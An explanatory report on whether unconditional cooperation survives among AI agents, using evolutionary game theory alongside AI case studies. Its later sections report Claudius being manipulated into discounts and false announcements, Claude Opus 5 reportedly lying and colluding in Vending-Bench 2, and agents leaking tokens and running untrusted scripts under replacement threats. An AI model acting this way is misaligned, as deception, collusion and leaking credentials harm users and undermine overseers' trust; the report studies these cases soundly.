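# Is unconditional benevolence exploitable and stable among interacting AI agents?

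## What unconditional cooperation is, and what "exploitable" and "stable" mean

Unconditional cooperation means helping every partner, at some sacrifice to oneself, whatever the partner does in return. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies like this one spread or disappear in a population according to how well they do against others. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the theory's central idea in a 1973 paper on conflict between animals, but the mathematics doesn't depend on genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the "evolution" can be cultural, with people adopting habits that seem to work for others. García and Traulsen's *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) applies the theory to artificial agents, which have to take opportunities to cooperate while avoiding exploitation by selfish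 agents.

Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025), in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, describe the unconditional cooperator as a player who never stops cooperating, never exploits and never retaliates. The lack of retaliation causes most of the trouble. When the same partners meet repeatedly, cooperation usually survives because a defector can expect defection in return. Pal and colleagues observe that a genuinely good person may be reluctant to retaliate, and that if everyone is reluctant, this deterrent stops working.

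Benevolent values, meaning final goals that give weight to the welfare of others, differ from unconditional cooperation, which is a fixed rule of conduct. The evolutionary models describe only conduct, so this report covers conduct first and discusses values after presenting the models.

### The donation game

The standard model of costly help is the donation game. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c and the other player receives a benefit b, with b greater than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

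| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 4 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 0 |

Defecting saves the cost of 1 in either column. It earns 5 where cooperating earns 4, and 0 where cooperating earns −1. Two players who each look only to their own payoff will therefore defect and get nothing, although both would have earned 4 by cooperating. Any game whose four payoffs rank in this order is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the donation game is a simple special case. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, as *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* notes for the same game with c set to 1.

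Much of the literature is about how selfish players might come to cooperate in such a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a slightly different reading, in which the game poses a choice between selfishness and altruism, because one move benefits the other player whatever that player does. Cooperating always raises the other player's payoff by 5, from −1 to 4 if that player cooperates and from 0 to 5 if that player defects.

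### Repeated play and five strategies

In a single round, a player has no earlier move to respond to. In the repeated game, the same two players play another round with probability δ after each round, so the expected number of rounds is m = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ = 0.9, they play ten rounds on average.

The uncertain ending is essential. If both players knew which round was the last, both would defect in it, because neither could retaliate afterwards. Defecting in the round before would then bring no further penalty, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out. This argument depends on a known last round, so it doesn't apply if another round may always follow.

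A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. The five strategies that matter most here depend on no more than the previous round. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes each as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. In the table, C is cooperation and D is defection, and each outcome lists the player's own move first.

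| Strategy | Rule | After CC, CD, DC, DD |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate (ALLC) | Cooperate in every round | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Always-defect (ALLD) | Never cooperate | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As TFT, but cooperate with probability q after a defection | 1, q, 1, q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after earning 5 or 4, switch after 0 or −1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

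Against a partner who always defects, the first five rounds go as follows. Generous tit-for-tat depends on chance, so the run shown for it is one of many possible.

| Player | Player's moves | Player's total | ALLD's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C C C C C | −5 | 25 |
| TFT | C D D D D | −1 | 5 |
| Generous TFT | C D D C D | −2 | 10 |
| WSLS | C D C D C | −3 | 15 |

In any pairing of the four cooperative strategies, both players cooperate and earn 4 points every round as long as neither makes a mistake. A single mistake is enough to reveal how the strategies differ. If one of two TFT players defects by accident in round two, the other copies the defection in round three while the first goes back to cooperating, and the two then take turns defecting. Pal and colleagues show that, in an endless game with rare errors, two TFT players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes,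 so they average (b − c)/2, or 2 points a round instead of 4. Generous tit-for-tat can break the cycle because sooner or later one player forgives a defection. Two WSLS players recover even faster. The player who defected by mistake earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 and switch back to cooperation.

ALLC does worse against WSLS, which exploits it without being a committed defector. A WSLS player that defects by accident earns 5, so it defects again. ALLC keeps cooperating, and the defection continues until another error ends it. Pal and colleagues give average payoffs of (2b − c)/2 for WSLS and (b − 2c)/2 for ALLC, or 4.5 and 1.5 in the running example.

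### How payoff becomes survival

So far, payoffs have only been scores. Evolutionary models add a second, slower process in which strategies that score well become more common. In Maynard Smith's original biological interpretation, set out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), a payoff is a contribution to reproductive success, so food, injury and time can be measured on one scale.

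For very large populations the usual model is the replicator dynamics. If a strategy has share x of the population and average payoff f, and the population as a whole averages F, then

dx/dt = x(f − F).

A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when its payoff is below, and the change is faster when the difference is larger. Both reproduction and imitation can lead to this equation. Suppose that each player occasionally picks another at random, compares payoffs and, if the other did better, adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that this rule also yields the replicator dynamics.

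In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, where each pair plays ten rounds, two TFT players earn 40 each and two ALLD players earn 0. When TFT meets ALLD, TFT earns −1 and ALLD earns 5, all in the first round. If TFT has share x of the population, its average payoff is 40x − (1 − x) and ALLD's is 5x. These are equal at x = 1/36, a little under 3%. TFT dies out if it starts below that share and takes over if it starts above it.

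Real populations are finite, so a strategy can spread widely by chance. The Moran process is the standard model of this. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, one member, drawn with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member drawn at random. García and Traulsen give e^(βπ) as an example of a formula for turning a payoff π into fitness, where β sets the intensity of selection; at β = 0, payoffs make no difference. If no new strategies arise, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy does so.

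Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give the formula for two competing strategies:

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₍N−1₎).

Here rᵢ is the fitness of a resident divided by the fitness of a newcomer when i members use the newcomer's strategy. If payoffs don't affect fitness, every ratio is 1, the denominator is N, and ρ = 1/N. This is because one current member's descendants eventually take over the population, and without selection each member is equally likely to be that ancestor. This neutral benchmark is 1% in a population of 100. Selection favours a newcomer whose fixation probability is above the benchmark and opposes one whose probability is below it. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) applies the same benchmark to populations on networks, averaging over the places where the newcomer might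 first appear.

The finite model can disagree with the infinite one. A lone TFT player in an endless sea of defectors is below the 1/36 threshold and always fails. Nowak and colleagues show that under weak selection, where the game has only a small effect on fitness, the condition for TFT to beat the neutral benchmark against ALLD becomes, with the payoffs above,

40(N − 2) − (2N − 1) > 5(N + 1).

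In any population of three or more, a lone reciprocator usually fails, but it succeeds more often than a neutral newcomer would, because reciprocators can spread by luck until they are common enough for payoffs to favour them. When selection is stronger, this advantage can disappear in very large populations, where early losses reduce the reciprocator's chances too much.

### Evolutionary and neutral stability

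Both models track change. Maynard Smith's notion of an evolutionarily stable strategy leaves the process aside and asks only whether a strategy, once everyone uses it, can keep out any rare alternative. Write E(I, J) for the payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, one of two conditions holds:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

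A rare newcomer meets residents almost every time, so the first condition compares how newcomers and residents score against residents. If they tie, the difference comes from the occasional meetings with newcomers, so the second condition requires residents to score higher against newcomers than newcomers score against each other. The totals for ten rounds without mistakes are enough to test three of the strategies.

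| Payoff to | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 40 | −10 | 40 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| **TFT** | 40 | −1 | 40 |

Each column shows what the three strategies earn in a population where nearly everyone uses the strategy named at the top. In the ALLC column, a defector earns 50 while the residents earn 40, so ALLC fails the first condition and is not even a Nash equilibrium. ALLD meets the first condition because it earns 0 against itself, while ALLC earns −10 and TFT earns −1. In the TFT column, TFT earns 40 and ALLD earns 5, but ALLC ties with TFT at 40. The second condition then compares what TFT earns against ALLC with what ALLC earns against itself. Both earn 40, so TFT is not evolutionarily stable.

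It does meet a weaker standard, neutral stability, which also allows the two sides of the last inequality to be equal. Rare newcomers can then match the residents but never beat them. Selection does not remove such newcomers, so their share can rise or fall by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. A population of reciprocators can drift a long way towards ALLC before a defector appears.

These verdicts depend on which rival strategies are considered. ALLD drops from evolutionary to neutral stability if we add a strategy that defects first and afterwards cooperates only if the partner has just cooperated. This strategy never cooperates with ALLD or with its own kind, so it earns 0 against both, just as ALLD does. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that when every possible strategy is allowed, the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, though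 it has infinitely many neutrally stable ones. García and Traulsen therefore warn that an engineered agent that is stable against the deviations its builders thought of may meet agents whose different internal architecture gives them other ways to deviate.

For finite populations, Nowak and colleagues define stability more strictly. A single newcomer must have lower fitness than the residents, and its probability of taking over the population (its fixation probability) must be below 1/N, the chance a neutral newcomer would have in a population of size N. Against TFT, ALLD meets the first requirement in a population of any size but, under weak selection, fails the second in every population of three or more. The classical definition counts ALLD as stable against TFT even though, in those cases, TFT replaces it more often than chance would.

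ALLC does no better among agents that learn than among agents that reproduce. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) examines two learning agents that play the repeated donation game and remember only the previous round. When exploration is rare, only three strategies can be best replies to themselves: ALLD, WSLS and "grim trigger", which cooperates until a defection and then always defects. ALLD is stable in all cases, and ALLC in none. TFT is not one of the three because, against a TFT partner, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same after every outcome, so the best reply is either to always cooperate or to always defect. With b = 5, c = 1 and the next round counting 90% as much as the current one, the best reply to TFT is ALLC.

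### Exploitable but not always displaced

In a game between two players, a strategy is exploitable if its partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating, and the gain comes at the strategy's expense. Over ten rounds, a partner of ALLC earns 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating, while defection lowers ALLC's total from 40 to −10. TFT loses a point to a defector in the first round but is not exploitable in this sense, because the defector earns 5 over the ten rounds and would have earned 40 by cooperating.

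Generous tit-for-tat lies in between, and its position depends on q. A defector collects 5 in the first round and then an average of 5q in each later round. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) shows that cooperation holds in large populations if q < 1 − c/(δb), which is about 0.78 here. A partner therefore still has reason to cooperate with a player who lets three in four defections pass, but gains more by defecting if the player lets four in five pass. ALLC is at the far end of this scale, with q = 1.

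Instability is a property of a whole population, and it depends on which other strategies are present and how payoffs affect survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example. Under the replicator dynamics, a population in which everyone cooperates stays that way forever if no defector appears, because the equations cannot introduce a strategy that is absent. Its members are still exploitable, and the population is unstable because any share of defectors above zero will grow.

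Unconditional cooperators can also persist when exploiters are present but don't gain enough to displace them. *High cost of survival promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2025) describes a model in which ALLC is evolutionarily stable because exploited cooperators seldom survive for long, so defectors soon stop gaining from them. The ratio of how long mutual cooperation lasts to how long exploitation lasts must exceed the ratio of the defector's payoff to the cooperator's. With payoffs of 5 and 4, mutual cooperation must last more than 1.25 times as long. The result concerns a world where exploitation is often fatal to the individual cooperator, even though the strategy is stable. In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, defectors win every pairwise encounter, but cooperators can persist beside them if they have a higher intrinsic growth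 rate.

A strategy can also be unexploitable without being stable. ALLD never cooperates, so nobody can exploit it, but TFT can still replace it in a small population.

Being exploitable does not lower an unconditional cooperator's payoff when all the other players are conditional cooperators. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), which studies sharing among players who can see one another's strategies, finds that unconditional and conditional cooperators earn exactly the same amount when there are no defectors. However, each unconditional cooperator adds a fixed amount to what a defector would earn if it joined the group.

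## How unconditional helpers are exploited and replaced

A lone defector in a large population of ALLC players earns 5 points a round, while the cooperators around it earn about 4. The 1-point difference is c, the amount a cooperator gives up to help, and it stays the same however common defectors become.

To see why, let x be the share of ALLC players in a very large population where partners meet at random. Everyone else uses ALLD. Any player meets a cooperator with probability x, so the average payoffs per round are

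ALLC: bx − c

ALLD: bx

The difference is c for every value of x. The benefit b drops out because ALLC helps cooperators and defectors alike. Raising b from 5 to 50 would greatly increase payoffs in an all-ALLC population, but it would not protect the population any better against defectors.

The average payoff across the whole population is x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx, which simplifies to (b − c)x. Putting this into the replicator dynamics gives

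dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so the ALLC share always falls. It falls slowly at first, when there are few defectors to copy, and fastest when the two types are equally common. With c = 1 and a population that starts with 1% defectors, the decline looks like this:

| Time | ALLC share | ALLC payoff | ALLD payoff | Population average |
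|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 3.95 | 4.95 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 93% | 3.65 | 4.65 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.22 | 3.22 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 20% | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 3% | −0.84 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The defectors end up far worse off than the cooperators were at the start. They still spread, because under replicator dynamics a strategy becomes more common whenever its payoff is above the population average, even while that average is falling sharply.

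### One defector among a hundred

In a finite population, the first defector may disappear by bad luck before it leaves any copies. Pal and colleagues calculate how likely it is to take over instead. They use a Moran process in which fitness is e^(βπ), as above, and set the intensity of selection β to 1. Their formula for a single ALLD player in a population of N − 1 ALLC players is

ρ = 1 / (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)), where r = e^(−c − b/(N−1)).

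This is the general fixation formula with every ratio equal to r, a cooperator's fitness divided by a defector's. The ratio is constant because a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by a constant amount, c + b/(N − 1). The small second term arises because players don't meet themselves, so a defector has one more cooperator among its N − 1 possible partners than a cooperator does.

For N = 100, b = 5 and c = 1, the lead is 1 + 5/99, or about 1.05, and r = e^(−1.05), or about 0.35. The terms in the denominator shrink so quickly that their sum is almost exactly 1/(1 − r). The fixation probability is therefore about 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer.

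In the remaining 35% of cases, the defectors almost always die out early by chance. Whenever the number of defectors changes, it rises with probability 1/(1 + r), about 0.74, and falls otherwise. A lone defector can easily die out this way, but a group of ten is very unlikely to. If defectors keep appearing, a failed invasion only delays the takeover. An ALLC population has a chance of 0.35⁵, or about 1 in 190, of surviving five separate invasions by a lone defector. By the same formula, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors has a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁶ of taking over, so in practice the change is permanent.

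The figure of 0.65 depends heavily on β. At β = 1, a defector is almost three times as fit as a cooperator, which is strong selection. At β = 0.1 the fixation probability is about 0.10, and at β = 0.01 it is 0.016, not far above the neutral benchmark. Population size matters less. At β = 1, the probability is 0.79 in a population of ten and 0.63 in a population of a thousand, so a larger population gives ALLC little protection. Pal and colleagues use this two-strategy contest as the baseline for testing whether other strategies can rescue ALLC.

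### Extortion

A committed defector gives nothing back, but other exploiters return some of the help they receive. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies that do this precisely. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy uses this power to claim the larger share. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, the extortioner's long-run payoff rises by χ points for every point the partner gains, where χ is the extortion factor.

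With b = 5, c = 1 and χ = 3, one extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 1/2 if the partner cooperated in the last round, and defects if the partner defected. TFT differs only in that it always cooperates after the partner cooperates.

Suppose the partner cooperates in a fraction p of all rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in p/2 of them, and the long-run payoffs per round are

Extortioner: 5p − p/2 = 4.5p

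Partner: 5(p/2) − p = 1.5p

The extortioner earns three times as much as its partner, whatever p is. An ALLC player always cooperates (p = 1), so it earns 1.5 while the extortioner earns 4.5. A partner who never cooperates (p = 0) holds the extortioner to 0 but also earns 0.

The same method works for other factors. The extortioner answers cooperation with cooperation with probability (b + χc)/(χb + c), and still always defects after a defection. Against ALLC this gives:

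| Strategy facing ALLC | How often it cooperates | It earns | ALLC earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 1 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| χ = 2 | 64% | 4.36 | 2.18 |
| χ = 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| χ = 10 | 29% | 4.71 | 0.47 |
| ALLD | 0% | 5 | −1 |

An extortion strategy with factor χ = 1 is ordinary tit-for-tat (TFT), according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*. Higher factors push the payoff of an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) towards 0 but never below it, because an extortioner has to leave its partner some reward for cooperating.

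That reward is wasted on ALLC, which would cooperate without it. An exploiter who knows that its partner is unconditional does better by defecting. Extortion makes more sense when the partner might adjust its behavior. A selfish partner facing the χ = 3 strategy earns 1.5p, so its best reply is to cooperate every time and accept the unequal split. If an exploiter isn't sure which kind of partner it has, choosing extortion over defection loses it only half a point a round against ALLC. It can also still profit from a partner who would have answered defection with defection.

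People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) paired human subjects with computer players that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Both kinds of strategy control payoffs in the same way, but the generous ones don't take the larger share. Once the subjects had learned how their opponents behaved, they cooperated about equally often with both. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

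Extortioners do much worse in a population, because they also meet each other. Each returns only half of the other's favours, so cooperation between them dies out and both earn 0. In a population of ALLC players and χ = 3 extortioners, where x is the share of ALLC players, extortioners average 4.5x and ALLC players average 4x + 1.5(1 − x). These averages are equal at x = 0.75. The extortioners' share grows when x is above 0.75 and shrinks when x is below it, so the population settles at three ALLC players to one extortioner, with both types averaging about 3.4.

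ALLC is exploitable in this mixture, but the extortioners don't displace it. A committed defector would earn 3.75 on entering, however, so it would spread and the mixture would not survive. *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Yandell, 2013) reports on a study that found that the selfish strategy Press and Dyson had identified fails over time in an evolving population.

### People who exploit helpful machines

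The models assume that exploiters take whatever gain is available. Whether people do this to a machine, and why the machine lets them, are empirical questions. An agent might give something away out of benevolence, because it gives weight to the other party's welfare. It might also do so out of poor judgement, because it miscalculates what a deal costs, or out of gullibility, because it believes a false story. All three produce the same losses, but the argument about unconditional benevolence concerns only the first.

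The best-known experiments on people come from Jurgis Karpus, a game theorist and philosopher at LMU Munich, and his colleagues. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), they ran nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, who chose whether to cooperate or act selfishly in different social encounters, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants said they expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but they betrayed the artificial agents for money much more often and reported little guilt about it.

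In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays the same extra amount whether the partner is a person or a program. Many participants evidently gave up that amount when playing with a person but took it when playing with a machine. Distrust can't explain the difference, since they expected the same level of cooperation from both. They exploited the benevolence they expected from the machine. Its judgement and credulity hardly mattered, because participants were meeting it for the first time and didn't need to persuade it of anything.

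Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the study's senior author, concludes that people will exploit a robot if they realize it will always cooperate. Karpus gives the example of a self-driving car waiting to join from a side road, and asks whether engineers should make it more aggressive if human drivers won't let a polite car in. The polite car has the same problem as ALLC. However, participants reported little guilt, and some of them may have thought that a machine has nothing to lose. If so, they were responding to what it was as well as to how it behaved.

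*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) finds that this exploitation of algorithms does not appear in every culture. It also cites earlier work in which AI-driven players induced people to cooperate over repeated rounds, when the people didn't know whether their partner was human. The 2021 result shows that some people take more from a partner they know is a machine and expect to be kind than they would from a person, but it doesn't establish a fixed human attitude to machines.

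### A shop run by a language model

*Project Vend* describes a test closer to real commerce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to make it misbehave.

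Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests.

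Helpfulness seems to explain the discounts, but the largest single loss came from quoting prices without researching them. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up easy profits that would have harmed nobody. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for cans of Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. A completely selfish shopkeeper could have made these errors of judgement.

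Even the discounts don't fit the donation game well, because in that game the recipient gains more than the giver loses. A $5 discount costs the shop $5 and saves the customer $5, so b equals c and there is no net gain. Claudius was also giving away the shop owner's money. An agent that cared about everyone affected, including the owner, would have had little reason to approve most of these requests. The model behaved more like someone who finds it hard to refuse whoever is asking.

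The second phase addressed many of these problems. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, December 2025) describes upgrading Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, and giving it better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, forcing the model to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. These changes did not make Claudius less kind, so their success suggests that much of the earlier loss came from poor judgement.

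Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The leniency had partly shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and store credits. Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A supervisor with the same disposition as the agent it supervises is a weak defence against exploitation.

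Other incidents in the second phase resulted from gullibility. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had voted to name the new CEO "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed him. When someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take control back. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, not knowing that a 1958 US law bans such contracts until someone told them.

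Anthropic attributes many of the remaining problems to helpfulness training, which it says led the models to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation is reasonable, but neither phase tested a version of the model without that training. The customers were also unusually determined. Some of the later improvement came because employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, the reporters found new ways to get things for free.

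Newer models have done well in a simulated version of the job. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over five runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about $11,200. According to a TechCrunch summary relayed in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), Opus 5 succeeded by lying and colluding. Language models that run shops therefore aren't always eager to please. The simulation doesn't test how such a model would treat colleagues asking for favours, but it does show that an agent can stop being an easy target by exploiting others.

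### Secrets traded for help

People exploited the AI in Project Vend, but AI agents can also exploit each other. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a study in which AI agents shared secrets when others offered them help, including tokens, which are strings of characters that work like passwords.

Udinmwen describes the models that revealed their keys as cheap coding models, so the finding may not apply to stronger ones. It may well apply to other kinds of secrets, though, and a commenter quoted in the article's headline predicts the same problem with any private information.

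A large simulation gives some support to that prediction. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) had thousands of language-model agents interact for a simulated month in online communities, on a platform modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Privacy violations were more common in extended social exchanges than in the single-turn tests that developers usually rely on.

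A bad trade explains the leaked tokens better than benevolence does. The agents were offered help in return, and Udinmwen reports that they gave up tokens to finish tasks on which they had stalled. An unconditional helper would not have needed the offer. The agents showed poor judgement, since a password is worth far more to an attacker than a little help is worth to the agent. They were also somewhat gullible if they assumed the other side meant well. Pressure also worked without any appeal to kindness. Udinmwen reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told that they would be replaced if they failed.

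## How tit-for-tat protects unconditional cooperators, and how the protection is lost

Defectors quickly take over a population of only unconditional cooperators. If enough players use tit-for-tat instead, a defector earns less than they do and fails to spread. This also protects the remaining unconditional cooperators, who do nothing to deter defectors themselves. But while defectors are absent, no selection pressure keeps tit-for-tat common, so the protection can gradually disappear unnoticed.

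### Axelrod's tournaments

TFT became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played every program against every other. The first tournament had fourteen entries, plus a program that moved at random, and the second had sixty-two entries from six countries (Axelrod, 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted TFT to both tournaments, and it won both. It was the simplest program in the first.

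A tit-for-tat (TFT) player is always either level with its partner or behind by the loss from a single round (Sigmund, 2010, *The Calculus of Selfishness*). TFT still won on total score, because it cooperated profitably with most partners and lost little to the others. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

A more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to the second, where it came 21st. How well forgiveness works depends on which other programs are playing. Mistakes also matter a great deal to TFT, but Axelrod's programs never made a move by mistake, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*.

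### When tit-for-tat keeps defectors out

Suppose that everyone plays TFT and one ALLD player arrives. The residents earn b − c in every round, for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The defector earns b in the first round with each partner and nothing afterwards. TFT therefore holds its ground if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, TFT keeps out constant defectors if the chance of another round, δ, is at least c/b = 0.2, so games need to last only 1.25 rounds on average. An exploiter who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns b and −c in turn against TFT. This earns more than steady cooperation only if δ is below c/b, so the same condition keeps out both kinds of exploiter.

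It is harder for TFT to enter a population of defectors. If TFT has share x there and games last m rounds on average, the expected totals are

TFT: x(b − c)m − (1 − x)c

ALLD: xb

The two strategies earn the same payoff when TFT's share of the population is x = c/((b − c)(m − 1)), and TFT spreads when its share is higher. For ten rounds, this threshold is the 1/36 found earlier, or about 2.8%. It falls quickly as games get longer.

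| Average rounds | δ | TFT share needed to spread among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.25% |

As shown earlier, chance can push TFT's share of a finite population above the threshold. Nowak and colleagues find that, under weak selection and in a large enough population, a lone TFT player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant whenever the threshold is below one third. In the running example, this holds when games last more than 1.75 rounds on average.

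### How many unconditional cooperators TFT can protect

Now let a share x of the population play ALLC while the rest play TFT. Without defectors or mistakes, everyone earns 40 over ten rounds. A rare defector earns 50 from each ALLC partner and 5 from each TFT partner, for an average of

50x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 45x.

This exceeds 40 when x is above 35/45, or 7/9, so defectors can invade once ALLC players make up more than about 78% of the population. In general, defectors can invade when x > 1 − c/(δb).

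The same expression set the limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, because a defector earns the same on average whether every partner forgives 78% of defections or 78% of partners forgive all of them. Longer games hardly raise the limit, which would be only 1 − c/b, or 80%, even if the game never ended.

Nothing holds the ALLC share below this limit. ALLC and TFT players earn the same, so the share moves by neutral drift. In a population of 100 TFT players, a single ALLC newcomer's strategy has a 1 in 78 chance of spreading to 78 members before dying out. The chance that at least one newcomer's strategy spreads this far grows as newcomers keep arriving.

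Cooperation can survive crossing the limit. Whenever defectors are present, TFT earns more than ALLC because it stops giving to them after the first round. Over ten rounds with a defector, TFT loses 1 point, while ALLC loses 10. TFT's share can therefore grow even while defectors are spreading. According to Sigmund, the outcome in a large population without mistakes depends on how much TFT is left when the defectors arrive.

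| TFT share when defectors arrive | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 22% | Defectors decline from the start |
| Between 2.8% and 22% | Defectors spread at first, then die out |
| Below 2.8% | Defectors take over |

In a population of 10% TFT, 90% ALLC and a trace of defectors, the replicator equations show the defectors' share climbing to about 43%, almost entirely at the expense of ALLC. By then the defectors are meeting too many TFT players and too few ALLC players, and they die out. The population ends up with 57% TFT and 43% ALLC, far better defended than before. Sigmund calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the defectors. However, the equations leave out chance, and in a small population the few remaining TFT players might disappear before they could recover.

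Frequent invasions by defectors therefore protect the cooperators, because each failed invasion makes tit-for-tat (TFT) more common. A long period without invasions is more dangerous because TFT's share of the population has time to drift below 2.8%, and then the next defector to start spreading ends cooperation.

### Mistakes make ALLC the better strategy

If players never make mistakes, ALLC can replace TFT only by luck, but selection favours ALLC when they do. In an endless game with rare errors, two TFT players fall into long runs of retaliation and average (b − c)/2, or 2 points a round. An ALLC player who defects by accident against TFT suffers one defection in return, and both then go back to cooperating. ALLC therefore earns close to 4 points a round in a population of TFT players who earn 2.

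Shorter games reduce the difference but don't remove it. If games last ten rounds on average and each move goes wrong 1% of the time, Sigmund's formulas give tit-for-tat 3.66 points a round against itself and an unconditional cooperator 3.92 against tit-for-tat.

In an infinite population, TFT doesn't disappear completely. When nearly everyone plays ALLC, a TFT player does very slightly better than an ALLC player, because it avoids the payoff loss from helping each time it answers an accidental defection. Without defectors, the population settles at about 3.3% TFT in the ten-round game and 0.5% in the endless one. Both shares are much too small to keep defectors out.

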